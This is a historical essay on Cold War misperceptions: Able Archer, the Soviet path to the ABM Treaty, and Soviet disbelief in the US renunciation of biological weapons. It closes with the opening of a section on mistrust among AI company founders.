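Miles thinks that the NATO exercise Able Archer did not frighten Soviet leaders, and that Western records could never have shown that it did, because they are evidence only of what American officials believed. Much of the other evidence comes from Gordievsky. Several authors have repeated his story from one another, and his telegram has yet to turn up in any archive. Miles used East German and Czechoslovak records instead. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak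 report gives Able Archer little more than a page.

Soviet intelligence also had better sources than observations of car parks. The Stasi had a spy inside NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, who reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet listeners monitored the circuits that NATO would use to release nuclear weapons and thought they would recognise a real order. RYaN's collection requirements did not include this kind of reassuring evidence, which would have been far more useful than the number of secretaries at work.

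The behaviour of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, also suggests that Soviet leaders did not panic. It held an emergency meeting on 2 September after the airliner incident, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Andropov was ill, but his bodyguards remembered no urgent visits to his bedside. In July 1981 he had told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and hoped to win by superiority alone. When a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American missile launch on 26 September 1983, the duty officer dismissed the report at once and the General Staff accepted his judgment, which it would probably have done less readily if it had expected an attack.

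Some of Miles's evidence is weaker. He relies on retired Soviet officials who say nobody was frightened. Their memories deserve the same caution as those of Hines's witnesses, some of whom are the same men. The KGB's archives have never been generally open to researchers. Miles also puts weight on the Soviet alert ending on 9 November, the day the NATO script turned nuclear, because a frightened military would hardly relax then. But The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, which summarises the board's report, says the alert ended when the exercise did.

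Soviet documents also record some concern. In February 1984 a colonel wrote in the General Staff's journal that the previous year's NATO exercises had been hard to distinguish from real preparations for a large attack. He may have believed this or may have been repeating the defence minister, whom he quoted on the same point. CIA analysts who later studied the war scare wrote that they did not know how far Soviet agencies had invented or exploited it.

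There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared the United States was acquiring the means to strike first, and that some Soviet air units prepared nuclear weapons during the exercise. There is hardly any evidence that the leaders expected an attack that week or considered launching one. Perroots was troubled by a more plausible danger. If he had recommended a precautionary alert, Soviet commanders would have seen American aircraft getting ready during a nuclear war exercise, and might have raised their own readiness further, even if neither side's leaders wanted or expected a war. Two CIA officials who replied to his memorandum agreed that another officer in his place might have recommended an alert, with possibly serious consequences.

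### What each side could have checked

The most informative facts about Soviet thinking, such as the 1972 exercise, were secrets that Washington had little chance of learning. But American officials could easily have examined their own reasoning. They could have applied Team B's method to American manuals and war plans to see whether it made the United States look bent on winning a nuclear war. They could also have appointed a second team of outsiders inclined to think better of Moscow. If the two teams had agreed on something despite their leanings, as they might have about the Soviet search for superiority, officials would have had good reason to believe it. Officials could then have asked what evidence would settle the remaining disagreements.

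Washington could have told Moscow more about Able Archer beforehand. A CIA memorandum of March 1984 shows that some officials were already considering advance warning of future nuclear exercises. Colin Powell, then a military assistant to the defence secretary, noted that another such exercise could show resolve or look like an intention to use nuclear weapons.

Moscow could have told its officers to report the signs that did not appear, and to spend a few months recording how many lights were on in the Pentagon on an ordinary night. It could also have tested its reasoning about the American silos, which depended on a guess that American scientists had done the same experiments and drawn the same conclusions. The two governments were negotiating over missiles for most of the 1970s, so a Soviet delegate could have asked why the silos stood so close together. The answer might have been evasive,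 but if it was technical, Soviet engineers could have checked it.

Reagan's intelligence agencies were still divided when he concluded that perhaps the Soviets really were scared of the United States, according to the National Security Archive. He wrote that he would like "to go face to face & explore this with them". His first summit with a Soviet leader came in November 1985.

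## How Moscow came to accept limits on missile defence, 1967-1972

By 1967 the Soviet Union had begun to deploy anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, around Moscow. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought such defences would leave both countries less safe, and President Lyndon Johnson used a summit that June to try to persuade the Soviets of the danger. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told McNamara he was looking at the problem the wrong way. Five years later Kosygin's government signed a treaty that all but banned ABMs, and scholars still disagree about why.

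### The American argument

McNamara thought a country could deter attack if it could absorb a surprise strike and still destroy the attacker, an ability he called assured destruction. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967) estimated that this required about 400 large warheads to reach the Soviet Union, which would destroy more than a third of its population and half its industry. He also said that planners must assume the worst plausible case about an enemy.

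Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, divides the case against ABMs into two claims. The first is that defences speed up the arms race. Suppose American planners want 400 warheads to get through, and do not know how well a new Soviet defence will work:

| What the defence would stop | What American planners assume | Warheads they prepare | Warheads that would arrive |
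|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (none built) | Nothing | 400 | 400 |
| Half | Half | 800 | 400 |
| A quarter | Half | 800 | 600 |
| Nothing (it fails) | Half | 800 | 800 |

Jerome Wiesner, a former White House science adviser, warned Johnson in January 1967 that missile defence could leave the Soviets worse off, according to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*. If the defence worked as well as the Americans feared, the Soviets would have paid for it and be no safer. If it worked less well, a war would kill more of them than if they had never built it. The argument assumes that the Americans would add warheads to overcome the defence, and that adding a warhead costs less than stopping one. If stopping one were cheaper, the defender would win the race.

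The second claim is that missile defences undermine crisis stability by making it more attractive to strike first. Suppose each country has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would leave the victim with 200, which is enough to deter an attack. If both countries then built a defence that could stop 200 warheads, it would do little against an attack by 1,000 but could stop the victim's entire reply. Whichever country struck first might escape unharmed, and in a crisis each would know that the other could see this too. The defence would also save some of the victim's missiles, so the advantage of striking first would be smaller in practice. As Rani points out, this claim would not have meant much to Soviet officers in the 1960s, whose plans still relied on preemption.

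McNamara held two different views of the Soviets he hoped to persuade. In a draft memorandum to Johnson, the U.S. Defense Department's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), he assumed that Moscow needed a deterrent much as Washington did. A few months later, a press report archived by Papers Past, *U.S. Nuclear Power*, quoted him as saying the Soviets had "an absolute religious fanaticism on the subject of defence". As evidence, he cited the fortune they had spent on anti-aircraft missiles that he considered obsolete. The first view is close to mirror-imaging and the second to what Johnston calls maximum difference imaging. But McNamara also traced the fanaticism to Soviet fear of an American first strike, although he thought America's record should have dispelled that fear.

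### Kosygin's answer

The Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes the summit at Glassboro, a college town in New Jersey, as the first time the United States put this case to Soviet leaders. Kosygin had already heard a version of it in London that February, when the British foreign secretary, George Brown, asked him to consider a mutual halt to ABMs. According to the U.S. State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), American notes on the British record, Kosygin replied that Johnson and McNamara seemed to be asking why anyone should build defences when offensive weapons were cheaper. He asked what kind of philosophy "concerned itself with killing people in the cheapest possible way".

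Kosygin told Brown he fully understood that one side's defences stimulated the other to build new offensive weapons, and that any child knew attack was easier to buy than defence. But he drew a different conclusion from McNamara. He argued that if every country perfected its defences, nuclear war would be "neutralized", whereas if everyone scrapped them, the savings would go into more missiles. He wanted nuclear disarmament. More evidence about costs or arms races would not have moved him much, since he and McNamara already agreed about most of it.

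Kosygin met Johnson on 23 and 25 June 1967, just after the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Johnson wanted to announce talks on ABMs that same day. Kosygin wanted to discuss the Middle East and Vietnam, and said that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. At lunch on the first day, Johnson asked McNamara to explain the American position, and McNamara proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin responded by attacking an earlier speech of McNamara's, which he understood as a call to stop building defences because they cost too much while offensive forces grew. According to a declassified government study in the Reagan Library, Kosygin called this a commercial approach to a moral problem. Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, added that the Soviets needed ABMs for protection against American missiles.

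Kosygin had argued in London, in effect, that defence is moral and attack immoral. The popular version of the story has him say this in the arms discussions too, but the official American summary of them, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, does not include the line. Much of the quarrel that day was about what the Americans were proposing. Johnson told Kosygin that afternoon that he had misunderstood McNamara and that the talks would cover offensive weapons too, but two days later Kosygin still objected that the proposals seemed to cover only defensive systems.

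In August the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, discussed the misunderstanding with his Soviet counterpart in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Thompson's letter about it, in the National Security Archive, Dobrynin said that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone, because the large audience had inhibited McNamara and Dobrynin had found him much more convincing in private. Thompson added that lunch had ended before McNamara finished. Dobrynin also complained that opponents of an agreement could produce technical arguments that a diplomat could not answer. Thompson took him to mean the Soviet military, and concluded that there had been a long debate inside the Soviet government.

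Thompson assured Dobrynin that Washington was not trying to freeze an advantage, but a Soviet official might reasonably have thought it was. The United States had more than 1,600 long-range missiles on land and at sea, and the Soviet Union was still catching up. Kosygin believed his country was doing more work on ABMs than the Americans were. A ban on defences alone would have stopped the Soviets where they thought they were ahead and left them behind in long-range missiles.

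### From Glassboro to the treaty

According to the U.S. State Department, Soviet leaders delayed arms talks by linking them to Vietnam and the Middle East. They eventually agreed to start, but in August 1968, on the eve of the announcement, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Formal negotiations began in late 1969. Nazarkin (2021) writes that the two governments took until May 1971 to settle on a permanent treaty on defences together with some restrictions on offensive weapons.

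The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive weapons in 1972. The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. Under these limits, neither country could defend its whole territory. The treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

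Scientists had been talking about ABMs for much longer. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from the two blocs when they had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy. American participants tried hard to convince their Soviet colleagues that missile defence was dangerous. The conferences also led to smaller meetings, including a Soviet-American study group on disarmament. *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (National Security Archive, 2021) quotes Paul Doty, an American scientist active in these exchanges, who in 1967 described mutual deterrence as an "unpleasant code by which to live" that had nevertheless worked.

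### Did the scientists persuade Moscow?

Two political scientists give ideas most of the credit, but they differ on how those ideas influenced Moscow. Adler argues in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) that American experts developed the theory of arms control, their own government adopted it as its basis for negotiating, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. Matthew Evangelista focuses on the Soviet side, arguing in *Unarmed Forces* that Soviet scientists who had met Westerners changed policy from within. He had to show how they did this in a system whose officials, according to Physics Today's review of the book, tended to regard scientists as amateurs.

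Rani reviews Evangelista's evidence. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American case. Later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who had met him before and after attributed the change to those meetings. At a 1967 conference a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABMs while a Soviet military official argued against, and the leadership noticed their disagreement. The National Security Archive holds an agenda for one unofficial meeting, which includes a Soviet proposal to discuss ways of reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin".

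Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* also describes a letter from the 1980s in which a group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s. The group wrote to ask whether American scientists had since changed their position, so it had a reason to remind them of their old arguments. A 1972 draft memorandum by the academician Mikhail Millionshchikov is weaker evidence. In the extracts shown by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, he credits Pugwash proposals with the ABM Treaty, but also with the test ban, the non-proliferation treaty and three other agreements. He was reporting to the Academy on 15 years of Pugwash work and wanted it to look worthwhile.

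All this shows fairly well that some scientists changed their minds, but it is much harder to show that they persuaded Brezhnev and Kosygin. They had the connections to do so, but Rani finds very little evidence of direct appeals. Soviet officials did begin to use the American reasoning, though perhaps only because the Americans negotiated in those terms. The dates also raise doubts, because if the head of the delegation changed his mind in 1964, he had still not persuaded Kosygin by 1967. Kosygin knew the argument by then, but he could have learned it from Western officials, which would fit Adler's account better than Evangelista's.

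### Money, technology and position

Kosygin certainly wanted to save money. In London he said he did not want to develop ABMs because they were very costly. At Glassboro, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he complained that agencies kept asking him for funds he could not give them. Time's *The ABM* reported that Soviet military spending roughly matched America's, excluding Vietnam, on an economy half the size, which would make the burden about twice as heavy. But ABMs were just as expensive in 1967, when Kosygin refused to limit them separately, and a government desperate for savings would hardly have delayed arms talks because of Vietnam. He also expected any money saved on defence to go into offensive missiles. Cost therefore helps explain why Moscow wanted some agreement, but not why it accepted this one.

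Others think that Moscow feared losing a contest in technology. The Soviets may have expected American defences to outdo theirs, or they may have stopped believing in their own. There is little direct Soviet evidence for the first explanation, and in 1967 Kosygin thought the Americans were doing less. The treaty's terms are at least consistent with that explanation, since Moscow could keep a system around its capital, where it had already started building, while the Americans gave up any defence of their whole country.

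The second possibility matters more for judging the scientists' influence. Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted an arms control success. If their advisers had all concluded that missile defence would not work, the two leaders could have traded it away and lost almost nothing, whatever they thought about stability. If some advisers were still hopeful, the leaders needed another reason to give it up, and the scientists had one. Rani considers the two possibilities about equally likely. Dobrynin's hint about military opponents suggests that the hopeful faction was still strong in 1967, but doesn't show that it lasted until 1971.

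By then the balance of offensive forces had plainly changed. In 1967 Kosygin would not discuss limits on defences unless the talks also covered offensive weapons. In 1972 his government accepted a permanent limit on defences and a temporary one on offensive weapons. Once the Soviets had largely caught up in missiles, a freeze no longer kept them behind the Americans, and American defences would have undermined the forces they had just built. In a later television interview, whose transcript the National Security Archive hosts, McNamara said that the Americans had "proved" to the Soviets that limits on offence could not survive without limits on defence. Moscow could accept that as a condition of the bargain without coming to believe that defence was wrong.

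*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at once. If so, the Soviet signature is weak evidence of which of these Moscow cared about. Most likely, scientists and American officials made the argument for limiting missile defence familiar in Moscow, and Soviet leaders found it useful once they had a large missile force to protect.

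### The argument changes sides

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences based partly in space. According to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present*, he wanted to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which is close to what Kosygin had hoped for in London. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes how the administration kept the old language of strategic stability but applied it differently. Officials now presented missile defence as stabilising, played down the ways it might not be, and emphasised the dangers of the Soviet weapons they wanted to reduce.

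Soviet scientists began making the argument that Americans had once made to them. They formed a committee under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, and his deputy and successor, Roald Sagdeev, led studies of how to respond. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* reports that in these studies, the scientists advised against copying the American programme because the Soviet Union could neutralise it much more cheaply with countermeasures.

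Each government's view of missile defence fitted its military position better than it fitted a fixed national attitude. In 1967 the Americans had the larger missile force and wanted to keep defences from blunting it. By 1983 the Soviets had a large force too, and the Americans proposed to build a shield. If a fixed Soviet devotion to defence had explained Kosygin's reply, as McNamara's remark about fanaticism implied, Soviet experts should have wanted a shield of their own. The scientists are a less clear test, because those whom Americans had persuaded in the 1960s would have opposed missile defence in 1983 whatever their country's position.

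Opinion on missile defence had also always been divided within each country. Johnson told Kosygin at Glassboro that many Americans wanted an ABM system, so Reagan's election may have brought an existing American view to power. Podvig (2013), working from Soviet documents, finds that the military, the defence industry and the political leadership disagreed about Reagan's programme, and that Soviet policy resulted from bargaining among them. He concludes that the programme seriously complicated arms control.

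At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, it was the Soviets who insisted on limiting defences. They offered deep cuts in offensive weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan would not restrict his missile defence programme. A year later they dropped the condition and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. If Soviet leaders believed their scientists about the countermeasures, they had less reason to let an unbuilt defence system hold up an agreement.

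## Why many in Moscow doubted that the United States had given up biological weapons, 1969-1992

In 1972, about six weeks before they signed the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons, which spread germs or the poisons that living things make. Each country could use satellites to spot the other's new missile defence sites, but not to see what its laboratories were growing. By then the United States was destroying its stocks, while the Soviet Union was secretly starting the largest biological weapons programme any country has ever run. Many of the people who worked in the Soviet programme thought that the Americans still had one.

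### A promise nobody could check

On 25 November 1969, after ordering a review that spring, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. According to the National Security Archive, he let research on defences against other countries' biological weapons continue. American and foreign reporters watched the disposal of the weapons. Some 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs, and Nixon gave most of the buildings at Fort Detrick, the army's research centre in Maryland, to the National Cancer Institute.

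Nixon's advisers had told him that germ weapons were impractical. Wright, writing on American policy, suggests that his 1969 decision to renounce them may have been a compromise with the government's critics, since it gave up the weapons with the least military use and kept the herbicides and tear gas that American forces were using in Vietnam. Although this made the decision easier for Washington, it also made it harder for Moscow to believe, because a Soviet officer who thought germ weapons useful would wonder why a rival had given them up without asking for anything in return.

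*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a faction in the Soviet defence ministry that saw no need for biological weapons in a nuclear age, and suggests that Nixon's decision to give them up may have strengthened its case. In the late 1960s the Soviet programme was so unproductive that, according to one of its scientists, the military considered ending it.

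Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1969. Moscow opposed the idea until 1971, and then the two superpowers negotiated the final text. They removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site checks. American officials had thought Moscow unlikely to accept inspections anyway. Cross (2021) quotes the American negotiator, who called the resulting Biological Weapons Convention a "gentleman's agreement".

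### The Soviet expansion

According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971. A new and supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, ran much of it. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, and at least seven or eight of its plants were ready to make thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. When Moscow ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

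The programme deceived its own staff as well. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) describe three levels of knowledge. At the first, employees heard that their institute did civilian work, some of which was real. At the second, they heard that it worked on defences against germ weapons. Only those at the third level knew that the work was offensive. Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, had 4,200 employees, of whom 30 had that clearance. (One senior scientist remarked that anybody but a child would have guessed.)

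Much of the pressure to expand the Soviet programme came from biologists who needed money. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to catch up on genetic engineering. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Milton Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the programme's most influential promoter. His main ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, and the idea that the Americans were secretly ahead was useful to both men.

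### What Soviet officials said they believed

Alibek and Handelman (1999) write in *Biohazard*, "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." Ken Alibek was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 and defected to the United States in 1992. He joined the programme only in 1975, so his "we" must include older colleagues. They thought the Americans had merely hidden the work better, and they were suspicious of the small army medical unit that stayed at Fort Detrick to study defences and kept growing.

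The KGB encouraged such suspicions. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which officers said that the Americans were doing offensive work and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do it too. The officers never offered evidence. Some listeners thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism.

Mirror-imaging probably contributed to these doubts. In 1970 an American army journal published "Ethnic Weapons", in which a doctor speculated about agents that might harm some ethnic groups more than others. A Soviet military journal would almost never have published such an article unless the authorities approved of the idea. Zilinskas thinks that Smirnov must have seen the article, and that Soviet officers would have judged it by their own country's rules.

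In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured Fort Detrick with three colleagues and complained that the visit was superficial. The site's conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, so they saw the buildings much as the army had left them. A suspicious visitor could not have told whether the army intended to return.

### The American deception

American intelligence gave Moscow a better reason for doubt. In 1964 the FBI and the US Army began Operation Shocker, which fed false information to Soviet intelligence. It concerned chemical weapons, though a few of the documents dealt with botulinum toxin, a poison made by bacteria. The Americans also used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for them, and other channels to mislead Moscow about which germs they had chosen for weapons. After November 1969 they added the claim that the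 United States was still running a secret offensive biological programme.

For about a year and a half, the president said in public that the programme had ended while American agents secretly told the Soviets that it had not. Intelligence officers tend to trust a secret source over a public announcement. Leitenberg writes that nobody outside the agencies involved had known about the messages on biological weapons or supervised them. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year. Nobody seems to know whether the Americans sent a final message to explain why they stopped.

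Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme that the American deception "may have led to" the great expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the book more cautiously, saying that the messages may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded that the messages did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention. None of his informants had heard of them, and the Central Committee papers that researchers obtained do not mention them.

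This silence is not very strong evidence, because the papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least 14 years after the decision, and laboratory scientists would not normally have seen reports from spies. But a Soviet decree of August 1967, to which Garthoff found a reference, is another reason to doubt that the deception caused the expansion. It called for new preparations in response to an apparently successful American programme. The Americans did have a programme at that time. The false messages told Soviet officials that this programme, which they already believed in, was continuing.

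### Sincere or convenient?

Belief in a secret American program probably varied with rank. Many laboratory workers had no source but the KGB and may well have accepted what it told them. Zilinskas assumes that the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence knew this was false, because they saw the raw reports, though no document confirms this. Generals and politicians received assessments from agencies that often exaggerated American strength, which helped to win money for weapons.

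Soviet public statements are no guide to what officials in Moscow believed. Moscow had been accusing the Americans of using germ weapons since 1949, and Central Committee documents from 1953 show that Soviet officials knew the charges about the Korean War were false.

The secrecy of the Soviet programme also counts against fear as its main cause. A government that feared American biological weapons would have wanted the Americans to know it could retaliate with its own, because an arsenal can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. The secrecy does not rule out fear, since the convention banned these weapons and gave the Soviet Union a reason to hide them. But it fits better with the hope of surprising an enemy who had disarmed.

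Even a sincere sceptic should have softened over time, because Soviet intelligence never found an American site where offensive work could have been going on. How much he should have softened depends on how likely he thought his spies were to find a hidden programme. Suppose that in 1972 he gave a 20% chance that the Americans had really stopped:

| Yearly chance of finding a hidden programme | Chance that they had stopped, after 20 years of finding nothing |
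|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 96% |

A Soviet official who knew about his own country's programme had reason to choose a low figure. Biopreparat had hidden dozens of facilities from the CIA for years, and he could imagine the Americans doing the same. Moscow's standard explanation was that the Americans had moved the work into universities and private companies, where nobody could find it. The top row of the table describes anyone who fully accepted that explanation, and failed searches would never change his mind.

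### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax, a disease that humans usually catch from infected animals. British and West German newspapers eventually carried reports of an accident that had killed about a thousand people. American analysts then reviewed satellite pictures and intercepted messages from that spring. According to the National Security Archive, they found that there had been roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and that the defence minister had visited. In March 1980 Washington asked Moscow whether germs from a military laboratory had caused the deaths. Moscow answered that people had eaten tainted meat.

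The American officials were relying on circumstantial evidence. An accident at the military laboratory would explain the decontamination trucks there much better than bad meat would, but a secretive government might have sent soldiers to deal with either.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, wanted medical evidence. He questioned Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986, and in 1988 some of them came to the United States and described 96 patients, 79 of them with intestinal anthrax. Meselson and several other American scientists found the account plausible. Livestock in the region did catch anthrax, and new human cases had kept appearing for about six weeks. People who inhaled the spores were usually thought to fall ill within days (Alibek's memoir still gives one to five), so a single cloud should have caused a short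 burst of illness. Families, however, might go on eating tainted meat for weeks.

The scientists also had reason to be wary of US accusations. In a single sentence of its booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Moscow of keeping an offensive germ programme and of supplying toxins to its allies in Southeast Asia. The first charge was right, but the second rested largely on "yellow rain", spots on leaves that Meselson and others identified as bee droppings. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Soviet programme never made the fungal toxins it was accused of supplying.

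But the scientists put too much weight on evidence that the accused government had chosen. One of the main Soviet speakers, Pyotr Burgasov, was a general and former deputy head of the country's biological defence effort. The KGB had seized the hospital records. A government covering up an accident would have prepared much the same presentation as one with nothing to hide, so the presentation should have barely changed how likely the scientists thought an accident was.

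Better evidence came out after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two Sverdlovsk pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from the KGB. In 1993 they and an American colleague published the results for 42 victims, whose chests showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes. Meselson had led a team to the city in 1992. The team used gravestones, an official list of 68 dead and interviews with families to work out where the victims had been during the day in early April 1979.

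Meselson and his colleagues published their map in *Science* in 1994. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. Tainted meat might have produced a cluster of cases around one market, but not a line of cases stretching into the countryside in the direction of one day's wind. The late cases were no longer evidence against an airborne cloud of spores, because experiments on monkeys had shown that inhaled spores can lie dormant in the lungs for weeks.

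The map established where the spores came from, but not whether the army wanted them for weapons or for protective work, for which the convention allows small quantities. The evidence about the army's purpose comes from people who worked in the programme. According to Zilinskas, the institute's main job was to mass-produce germs for weapons.

Several times during the Carter and Reagan administrations, American diplomats asked Moscow about the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials accused them of harming the Biological Weapons Convention or destroying détente. It would have been more useful to ask where each victim was on 2 April. Officials who were sure that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak could have answered, and a refusal would have given the Americans some reason to doubt that explanation.

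### The visits

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The British and American governments protested privately in May 1990. Alibek took the official denial to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme too. Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the defence industry for the Politburo, had told him about it in a three-page memorandum, adding that the Americans were doing the same. Western leaders, ministers and officials pressed Gorbachev or his foreign minister to end the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. When Gorbachev denied having one, he added that he had heard the Americans did. He may have believed this, since the KGB controlled much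 of what he was told, but it was also a convenient reply.

The two sides eventually agreed to inspect each other's sites. An American participant told PBS that Soviet officials stonewalled the Western team in London for two weeks in December 1990 before inviting it to Moscow in January. The visitors left convinced that Biopreparat was doing offensive work.

Thirteen Soviet scientists, officers, diplomats and spies made the return visit in December 1991. Military intelligence briefed them beforehand with satellite photographs of suspicious American buildings. Alibek was stunned, because he had helped to run Biopreparat for three years and had never seen them. This suggests that nobody had been trying very hard to find the American programme. Biopreparat's director, General Yuri Kalinin, told one delegate to come back with evidence of American weapons, whatever he saw.

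At Fort Detrick the delegation asked to see a round building that the briefers had identified as a test chamber. It held a pile of grey powder. The leader of the military group tasted it and found it was road salt. Another officer climbed on a laboratory bench and pulled out ceiling tiles. Alibek learned that the Americans had two anthrax specialists, while his organisation had two thousand.

Dugway, a test site in Utah, alarmed him at first because its layout resembled a Soviet weapons plant in Kazakhstan. But the doors were rusty and creaked, and there were no animals or cages. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, where the Americans had once filled bomblets with germs, he found a dusty notebook on the floor with entries from 1973. Scientists there were now grafting bird skin onto mice to study transplant rejection.

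Alibek concluded that the Americans had given up biological weapons. So did Lev Sandakchiev, the head of Vector, who said of Dugway, "They're doing nothing here." Most of the officers disagreed. One dismissed the trip as "eyewash", and another stopped the bus to climb a water tower. The scientists took the empty rooms and friendly answers to mean that there was nothing to find, but the officers thought the Americans were hiding their work well. Alibek had leaned toward the officers' view early in the trip because he knew how carefully he had rehearsed his own staff for Western visitors.

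The delegation's report was ten pages long and contained no proof of a weapons programme. According to Alibek, Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary claiming that the report did contain proof, and the army's biological weapons directorate recommended that offensive research continue.

Most of this story depends on Alibek's memoir, which he wrote with a journalist after he defected. The book also describes planning to put anthrax on SS-18 intercontinental missiles. The University of Maryland slides reject that claim and note that he did not mention it when American officials debriefed him. He also had a reason to present himself as the man who saw through the lies. But the slides give some support to his account of the summary, because they also say that Kalinin and the head of the directorate advised Boris Yeltsin's new government to continue the programme.

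### What would have made the renunciation believable

If the officials who planned Nixon's announcement had asked every agency what it was telling the Soviets about germ weapons, they could have ended the false messages that contradicted it in 1969. Repairing the damage later was harder because admitting the deception would have exposed Polyakov, who was still spying for the United States.

The Americans could also have invited Soviet experts back every year after Petrovsky's visit. One tour of a half-empty building proves little, but a decade of cancer research would have been hard to fake in front of specialists. Production is easier to judge than research, because the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon and an inspector cannot see which the researcher intends. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* argues that making reliable germ weapons takes large plants,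 field tests and special munitions. Visitors who could look for those things, and trace where the 2,200 former employees had gone, would have had a fair chance of noticing a programme big enough to matter.

After 1971 Moscow had a strong reason not to seek such visits to American sites, because the Americans would have asked for the same access in return. The Soviet government refused inspections to protect its own programme, and so gave up its best chance of learning that the Americans had none. This problem outlasted the Soviet Union. Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and banned it that April, and in September Russia promised to open its military laboratories. British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994, according to UK Parliament records. Russian negotiators then stalled the process by using their own right to visit Western sites.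 The process had ended by 1996, and Russia never opened the military laboratories.

Evidence of American restraint also had to pass through people whose jobs depended on doubting it. Before leaving Moscow, the 1991 delegation could have agreed on what an abandoned weapons plant would look like, as Jervis advised officials to do, and its members could have reported separately. The Kremlin would then have seen that the scientists with the most experience of making biological weapons had found no sign of them.

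## How AI companies judge the danger and one another

The founders of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced it in December 2015. One of their aims was to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which they feared Demis Hassabis might create. Hassabis ran DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In 2017 the founders began to suspect each other of wanting the same power.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought the result would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes these lines from emails that came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes another message from the court papers, whose sender thought a good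 future was very unlikely unless someone slowed down DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

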